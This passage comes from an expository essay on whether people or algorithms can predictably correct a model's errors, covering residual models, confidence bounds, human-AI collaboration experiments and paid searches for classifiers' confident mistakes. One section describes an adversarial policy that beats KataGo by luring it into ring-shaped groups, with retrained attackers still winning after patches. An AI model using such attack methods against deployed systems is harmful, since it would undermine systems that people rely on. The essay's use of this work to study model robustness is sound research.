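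The assumptions carry over less well. The noise must be independent of the features and have the same distribution in every case. Hospital outcomes don't meet this condition, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.0475 at a 5% risk and 0.25 at a 50% risk. If the patients with the most influence on the predictions have unusually little noise, overfitting does less damage than L implies, and the bound can be positive even when there is nothing to predict.

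Chen and colleagues handle uneven noise in their financial data by rescaling each series using its recent mean and spread. The natural equivalent for probability forecasts is to divide each residual by √(f(X)(1 − f(X))). If the model is efficient, every rescaled residual has mean zero and variance one. The shapes of the distributions still differ, and forecasts close to 0 or 1 can produce very large values, so researchers would have to check by simulation that the bound holds on their data.

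The bound also doesn't cover boosted trees, random forests or neural networks that learn their own features, because the weights in these methods depend on the outcomes, as Bryzgalova (2026) points out in a critique also titled *Limits To (Machine) Learning*. Researchers who prefer these methods could fit a ridge regression (a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero) to the same features and compute the bound from that. With few features, the bound has almost no effect. Bryzgalova calculates a gap of about 0.003 for a regression with two coefficients fitted to 720 months of data. The bound might help if V is a photograph described by a thousand numbers, but not if V is five cues on a nurse's form.

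The evidence that the bound reflects real patterns is mixed. In simulations where Chen and colleagues knew the true predictability, their 95% confidence limit stayed below it, as it should. On real data, their best model matched the bound of 10% for changes in the Treasury bill rate, but it reached only 2% for monthly share returns, where the bound was 19%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a pattern that is very hard to learn. Bryzgalova suggests that the method may instead inflate the bound, since the bound depends on a small difference between large numbers. For example, with a gap of 2.0, lowering R² from −1.70 to −1.80 reduces the bound from 10% to 6.7%. For share price volatility, switching between two standard ways of generating features changed the bound from 17% to zero.

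For a residual model, a positive bound is a good reason to try other methods before accepting a null result. It doesn't prove that exploitable error exists or indicate what the correction would be.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

Tests of market efficiency have a related ambiguity, which Eugene Fama calls the joint-hypothesis problem. In an interview with Joe Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*, Fama said that nobody can test whether a market is efficient without a model of how it sets prices. Any test of efficiency therefore also tests the economist's theory of expected returns.

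For example, shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value have tended to earn higher returns. Investors may be underpricing these shares, or the extra return may compensate for greater risk. Fama and Kenneth French favour the risk explanation, but the economics site Econlib notes that their interpretation is subject to the same problem. Economists can avoid the problem by studying betting markets. A football match settles a bet within hours, so they can compare the price with the result without a theory of long-term risk.

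Tests of a predictive model are more like tests of the betting market. The outcome shows directly how far off the forecast was, so researchers can identify a gain on new cases without a theory of what the forecast should have been. But a null result could still mean either that the model is efficient or that the test could not detect the exploitable error. Researchers can separate these explanations more easily than economists can, because they can plant errors and check whether the test finds them.

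### Paying people to find confident errors

All the tests so far use whatever cases arrive. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (*Beat the Machine*, 2011) instead paid people to look for a model's mistakes. They studied two models that screened web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk submitted the addresses of pages they expected a model to misjudge, and trusted reviewers checked the pages. The base pay was one cent, with a bonus of up to 50 cents that grew with the model's confidence in its wrong answer.

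The researchers revised the design several times. At first, workers did not know whether they had succeeded until the reviewers responded, so the researchers added an immediate display of the model's classification. Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the model had flagged as offensive, because those were easy to find. The researchers wanted offensive pages that the model had classified as harmless, an error far more damaging to an advertiser, so they split the job in two and paid for each kind of error separately.

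In the final version, the hate speech model misclassified 27% of the pages workers submitted, compared with 9% of a random sample that deliberately included many pages the model was unsure about. For adult content the figures were 25% and 16%. The errors workers found were also worse. In a quarter of them, the model was fully confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas most errors in the random sample were near misses.

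The errors the workers found also had something in common. A new classifier trained on some of them could sort others correctly, but it did poorly on the errors from the random sample. Attenberg and colleagues conclude that the workers had found whole areas that the model missed. A residual model could learn this kind of pattern, although the researchers didn't test a correction on ordinary pages.

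Ordinary data would contain too few such errors to reveal them. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 95% accurate on each kind of page, when one page in a thousand contains hate speech. It would miss hate speech on one in every 20,000 pages overall. A random sample of 7,800 pages, enough to detect a 1-point gain in the earlier example, would contain about eight pages of hate speech. About two times in three, the sample would include none that the classifier missed. Even a perfect correction for these misses would raise accuracy by only 0.005 of a percentage point. The firm would also rarely learn about them in normal use, because nobody reports the true label of a page that passed.

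Image classifiers have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 competition that rewarded people for finding photographs that leading models misclassified. The competition was held because standard test sets contain too few difficult and ambiguous images.

A search can show that a model makes a certain kind of error, but not how often. Workers may have tried dozens of pages for each one they submitted, and anyone who tries enough pages will find a few errors by luck. To measure a gain, researchers need to identify a pattern in the errors and test it on new cases. If workers noticed that a classifier misses insults aimed at a particular small group, researchers could collect 500 random pages that mention the group and compare the corrected answers with the original ones. A ten-point gain on those pages would be easy to detect, even if overall accuracy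 didn't visibly change.

### An upper bound on the gain

A null result can still put an upper limit on the gain. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured gain gives a limit that lies above the true gain 95% of the time. Suppose that out of 500 cases, only the combined system is right on 25 and only the model is right on another 25. The measured gain is zero and the limit is 2.3 percentage points. With 7,800 cases and the same proportions, the limit is 0.6 percentage points. Reporting these limits is more informative than reporting "no significant gain", which describes both results.

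However, they apply only to the rule the algorithm happened to learn. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients aged 30, 50 and 70, training produced a rule that never defers. Its gain is exactly zero, with no uncertainty, but a better rule would have improved on the model.

To cover a whole class of rules, researchers can calculate the limit for every rule in the class and take the largest. The best rule's limit is above its true gain 95% of the time, and the largest limit is at least as high, so it covers the best rule too. If researchers treat those 1,000 patients as fresh test data, deferring on everyone under 40 has a measured gain of 1.0 point and a limit of 1.9. Deferring on everyone over 60 does equally well, and every other cut-off has a lower limit. The researchers could therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no age cut-off would raise accuracy by more than 1.9 points. If the class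 also includes rules that defer on any combination of the three age groups, the limit rises to 3.3 points.

Widening the class therefore weakens the claim. It also makes the largest limit harder to find, because the hardness results for linear rules apply to the search when there are many inputs. If V is as detailed as a photograph, no amount of data can bound the gain over every possible function of V, because no two cases look the same.

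A bound also applies only to a particular expert, loss and population. A limit on what emergency doctors could add doesn't apply to a specialist in bleeding, and a limit on accuracy doesn't rule out better probability estimates. A low limit on the average gain also allows large gains for a few people. An overall limit of 0.6 points is compatible with a 30-point gain among one patient in fifty, if some rule in the class can pick those patients out.

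### When repeated null results are good evidence

A null result is stronger evidence of efficiency when the test was more likely to detect a gain if one existed. Consider a test with 80% power to detect a gain of 1 point. It will come out null 97.5% of the time if there is no gain, and 20% of the time if the true gain is 1 point. A null result therefore favours no gain over a 1-point gain by about 5 to 1, and three independent null results favour it by more than 100 to 1. With 500 cases per test and 10% disagreement, three null results would favour it by only 1.3 to 1.

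Those odds compare no gain with a gain of 1 point, so a gain of a tenth of a point could still exist. They also depend on the tests being independent. If ten tests all omit what the patient told the doctor, the tenth adds almost no evidence to the first. A convincing series would vary whatever might have made a test miss a gain, by using different doctors, richer records, several learning methods and more than one loss. The tests would also need to find planted errors, and a paid search would need to turn up no pattern that anyone could use on fresh cases. A model that passed all of this could reasonably be treated as efficient for practical purposes, at least relative to people like those who took part.

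The case for efficiency is stronger still if there was already reason to expect it. Arbital recommends being as sceptical of anyone who proposes to correct an efficient system as an economist would be of an uncle who boasts about his profits from General Motors shares. An ordinary chess player should be just as sceptical about out-thinking a modern chess program. The program has the same information and calculates much further, so a move that looks like a mistake is probably one the player hasn't understood. A few failed attempts to out-guess the program are enough to confirm this.

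There is less reason to doubt a doctor who has information from patients that the bleeding score lacks. Comparing a fixed model with a market also overstates how efficient the model is likely to be. Traders can profit from a predictable error in a share price, and their trading moves the price until the error is gone. Arbital contrasts this with a company that keeps a bad chief executive for years because the many investors who know it is a mistake can't profit by correcting it. A hospital's risk score is more like the company, since its predictable errors can last as long as the hospital uses it. Years of use without complaint are therefore much weaker evidence of efficiency than a well-designed test.

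## What a success shows, and who could use it

A gain on new cases shows that some of the model's error was predictable, but it doesn't show that a person could have predicted it. A deferral rule or a residual model combines what a person knows with what an algorithm has learned from hundreds or thousands of past outcomes.

### One person, three kinds of help

In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person was less accurate than the model, but overruling the model only when the person said "surely no" gained 8 right answers. Whether this person could exploit the model's errors depends on what help they get.

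When they decide alone, they overrule the model whenever they lean towards no. They do worse than the model because they don't know how often their "probably no" is wrong. If someone tells them to overrule the model only when they are sure, they get the whole gain without a computer. An algorithm that collects their replies and applies the same rule does equally well.

People can apply a correction themselves only if it is simple. The nurse who overreacts when she senses that a prediction is wrong could follow advice to move a fifth of the way from the model's answer towards her own, but she couldn't apply a correction with 200 coefficients, or one that a neural network computes from a photograph. A screen could show her the corrected number, but then the computer, not the nurse, would be exploiting the error.

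Deferral and residual tests measure what an algorithm can do with a person's answers or observations. A gain doesn't show that the person could have exploited the error, with or without instruction. To find that out, researchers have to show people the model's answers and let them decide, both before and after explaining the rule.

### Patterns that appear only in hindsight

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which nobody could have used the pattern at the time. In *Market efficiency in the age of big data*, Martin and Nagel (2022) model investors who predict companies' payouts from a large number of known characteristics. The investors don't know how much each characteristic matters, so they estimate it from past data, using Bayes' rule and correct prior beliefs. They don't care about risk and the interest rate is zero, so a share's price equals its expected payout. The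 return is therefore the investors' forecast error, which is the exact counterpart of a residual.

These investors use their data perfectly and still make errors that correlate with the characteristics. Some characteristics coincided with high payouts by chance, so investors overrate them. To guard against this, investors shrink all their estimates towards zero, which makes them underrate the characteristics that matter. An economist who later has returns the investors hadn't seen can detect both kinds of error. In simulations with 1,000 companies and more than 500 characteristics, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time found predictable returns over 90% of the time, even after investors had learned from four periods of about a decade each.

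The patterns in those returns are real, but no investor could have profited from them, because finding them required the returns themselves. When the economist estimates the pattern in one period and trades on it in another, the average profit is zero. Martin and Nagel found something similar in American share prices, using each share's returns over the previous ten years as predictors. A regression over five decades picked up well-known patterns such as momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising. Predictions that used only the preceding 20 years of data were much weaker, and in recent years they had almost no value.

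Residual models need a stricter rule than investors do, because a fixed model doesn't learn from new outcomes. Suppose a model predicts the length of stay for a rare condition by averaging ten past patients, and individual stays have a variance of 9. Chance error in that average adds an expected 0.9 to the model's mean squared error. A residual model fitted on the next 1,000 patients would estimate the error almost exactly and reduce the mean squared error on further patients from 9.9 to about 9. This gain on held-out cases is real, but it comes from having 1,000 more outcomes. A doctor who had seen only the same ten patients could not have known whether the model's average was too high or too low.

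To test what a person could have exploited, researchers should split the records by date and fit the correction only on outcomes the person could have known when each test case arrived. They can also retrain the original model on the same extra outcomes. If the retrained model does as well as the correction, the gain came from more data.

Martin and Nagel also warn against using an ordinary significance test on trading profits from a single period. Every month's profit in that period depends on the same mistaken estimates, so the months aren't independent evidence about how well investors learn. Similarly, thousands of held-out patients may all be used to test one trained model with one set of chance errors. A significant gain then shows that this copy of the model is wrong in a predictable way, but not that the training method is flawed.

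### Combining two forecasts without a record of their errors

A person who sees a model's forecast has to weigh it against their own, usually without knowing how their errors and the model's are related. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this problem remains even when the person and the model are both calibrated. A strategy is any fixed rule that turns their two probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following whichever is more confident. A strategy is reliable if it is at least as accurate as the less accurate of the two on every possible set of cases.

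The theorem is that every reliable strategy in effect always follows the same party, either the person or the model. Any other strategy will do worse than both on some set of cases. A hypothetical set of 200 cases shows how.

| Person's forecast | Model's forecast | Cases | Truly yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

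Both parties are calibrated, since 90 of each party's hundred 90% forecasts come true, and so do 40 of its hundred 40% forecasts. Each party is right in 150 of the 200 cases. When they disagree, their forecasts average 65%, so averaging gives a yes, and so does following the more confident party. But the true answer is no in all 20 of those cases, so both strategies are right only 140 times. Someone with a record of past cases would notice that disagreement always means no, and would be right 160 times.

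The theorem doesn't apply to deferral rules and residual models because they learn from such records, which an unaided person doesn't have. Peng and colleagues identify one exception. A calibrated party who is completely certain is always right, and so can safely overrule the other. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the other party may disagree in exactly the 5% of cases where the first is wrong.

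People's certainty is rarely that trustworthy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 29% of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true, and 16% of those they rated as definitely true were false.

The amount of evidence the person and the model share also matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A single alarm means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two independent alarms mean an 83% chance. But if both alarms come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds almost nothing, and a doctor who counts it as fresh evidence will be far too confident. Amin and colleagues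 prove that the benefit of advice equals the value of the information it adds minus the loss from using it badly, so informative advice can leave a person worse off.

### What people do with a model's advice

People who see a model's advice and make the final decision usually do worse than a more accurate model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Where the AI was better alone, people with AI did worse than it by 0.54, so on balance their changes to its answers did harm.

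Where people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which some participants also read how accurate the AI was on each type of case. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI on the reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with the AI on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

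Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included feedback, and people can hardly learn a rule for correcting a model if they never find out when it was wrong. Compared with the better of the person and the AI, the combination scored 0.12 standard deviations higher with feedback and 0.17 lower without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, since none of them compared people with and without feedback.

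Radiologists had the same difficulty in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's forecasts. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on the AI's accuracy and fifty X-rays with its output. The forecasts moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not significantly improve. The forecasts made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when the AI was unsure.

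Yet the radiologists had information that could have corrected the AI. The AI's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A simple statistical combination of a radiologist's own estimate and the AI's reached 0.88. An algorithm with the radiologists' estimates could therefore exploit the AI's errors, but most of the radiologists would have done better to copy the AI. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its forecast as independent of their own view, although both came from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds that people give AI advice too little weight when it comes as a recommendation in words.

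Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists improved more with the advice if they were less accurate to begin with or if their confidence matched their accuracy. The evidence is mixed, because Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same experiment that could not predict who would benefit.

People can also trust a model too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists deliberately wrong AI suggestions on 12 of 40 mammograms. The share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In other research, wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. Anyone who collects people's answers for a deferral or residual test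 should therefore record them before showing the model's answer, because seeing it may lead people to drop correct answers that the test needs.

Records from everyday practice can't easily show whether people's corrections are good. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed 389 radiologists at a large hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and fewer later. They may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped checking.

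The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky comes closest to measuring all three kinds of help. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024.

| Who decides | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People who don't see the AI's forecast | 68.9% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
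| People who see the AI's forecast | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise | 74.9% |
| Algorithm that combines both forecasts | 75.3% |

People who saw the forecast did no better than the AI alone, so on average they did not exploit its errors. The rule in the fourth row follows the AI when it puts the chance that a statement is true below 33% or above 69%, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person who can see the forecast. The researchers chose these limits with one group of participants and tested them on another, and the rule's gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone was highly significant. The rule is simple enough that a person could follow it and exploit the AI's errors. But a computer applied it in the experiment, and people who know the rule may still overrule a confident AI.

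### Learning to beat a Go program

In the board game Go, a person learned to exploit a program far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an algorithm trained to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The algorithm learned to exploit KataGo's tendency to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring. The attacker leads KataGo into building such a ring, then surrounds and captures it. The attack worked even when KataGo searched ten million steps per move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, then learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

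Humans had lost to the best programs for years before this discovery, which suggested that no human could outplay them. But those players were unaided, and ordinary games rarely contain the rings that the attack needs. An algorithm found the attack by search, and it turned out to be simple enough for a person to use. Radiologists who receive a list of probabilities get no comparable instructions, and no quick sign that what they did has worked.

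Go tests a program's choice of moves, but efficiency in the sense used here concerns estimates. Arbital calls the counterpart for choices instrumental efficiency, which means that a person can't think of a better strategy than the agent's. Go programs also estimate their chance of winning, so the two are linked here. A player who recognises a doomed ring of stones before the program does can tell that the program's estimate of its chances is too high.

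KataGo's developers tried to remove the weakness by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retrained attackers found new versions of the trick. One won 65% of its games against the KataGo of December 2023. The developers added positions from those games too, but another attacker, which aimed for larger and more elongated rings, won 56% against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched deeply. The training helped, since these win rates are lower than those against the original program, but it did not remove the weakness, even though people find the positions easy to play correctly.

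### Successes that come from the records

Some gains reflect how researchers recorded the outcomes. If other experts decide which answers count as right, a person can score well by making the same mistakes they do. Suppose radiologists generally mistake a certain harmless shadow for disease, and it appears on 5% of X-rays. A model that learned from biopsies calls these patients healthy, and a panel of radiologists marks it wrong. Deferring to a radiologist on these images would appear to raise accuracy by 5 points but would actually lower it by 5 points. This can happen even if the radiologist under test isn't on the panel.

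In the radiology experiment, five chest specialists set the standard for correct answers, and a condition counted as present if their average estimate of its probability was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues describe accuracy as agreement with this standard instead of with the truth, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for instance, can be seen only in imaging, surgery or an autopsy. The researchers reached similar conclusions when they set the standard in several other ways.

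Later test results would avoid experts' shared habits, but doctors order tests only for some patients, which economists call the selective labels problem. Suppose each of 1,000 patients has a 10% chance of a disease, and a model correctly forecasts 10% for all of them. A doctor picks 200 at random for a test, which finds 20 cases. If the hospital's records count the other 800 as healthy, a residual model that uses the doctor's choice will lower their forecasts to zero. The mean squared error on the records falls by 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008, even though the doctor's choice gave no information about who was ill and about 80 of the untested patients have the disease. Leaving out the untested patients removes this false gain, but the result then covers only the kinds of patients doctors choose to test. The radiology panel avoided the problem by judging every X-ray.

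A gain can also be mistaken for better judgement when it comes from information the model never received. When Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists a patient's clinical history, including vital signs and laboratory results, the radiologists' average error was 4% lower than with the X-ray alone. The AI never had the history, but the radiologists did when they made the estimates used in the combination that reached an AUROC of 0.88. Some of the improvement over the AI's 0.85 may therefore come from the history rather than from skill at reading X-rays. Repeating the calculation with estimates based on the X-ray alone would separate the two. The fact-checkers had a similar advantage, since they could search the web and GPT-4o could not.

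### Building the correction into the model

Once people know how to correct a model, its developers can often build the correction into the model. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be efficient because it would make such corrections to itself. A commenter on Arbital turns this argument into a short proof, which assumes that an AI never keeps a bias it knows about and that it predicts its own errors better than people can. It follows that the AI would already have corrected any error people could predict. The proof depends mainly on the second assumption, which current models don't necessarily satisfy. Llama3-70B, for example, had no advantage over another language model in predicting its own mistakes.

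If a correction uses only X, the developer can add it to the model's answer or retrain the model, and people lose that advantage. If the correction uses the doctor's own answer, the hospital has to either keep asking the doctor or start recording what the doctor noticed, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners, and give that to the model. People's advantages are most likely to last when they depend on things nobody has found a way to record.

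A developer can train a program on its known failures and still leave the underlying weakness in place, as happened with the Go programs. So after an update, researchers need to let people look for new versions of the old error as well as recheck the original examples.

Gains can also disappear when a better model replaces the one researchers tested. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen to their fact-checking system if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best division of labour would still send some statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They used the earlier participants' answers and assumed that people would respond to the new model's forecasts as they did to the old ones. If the estimate is right, the 1.6-point gain was specific to GPT-4o without web search and is poor evidence of what the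 same people could add to its successors.
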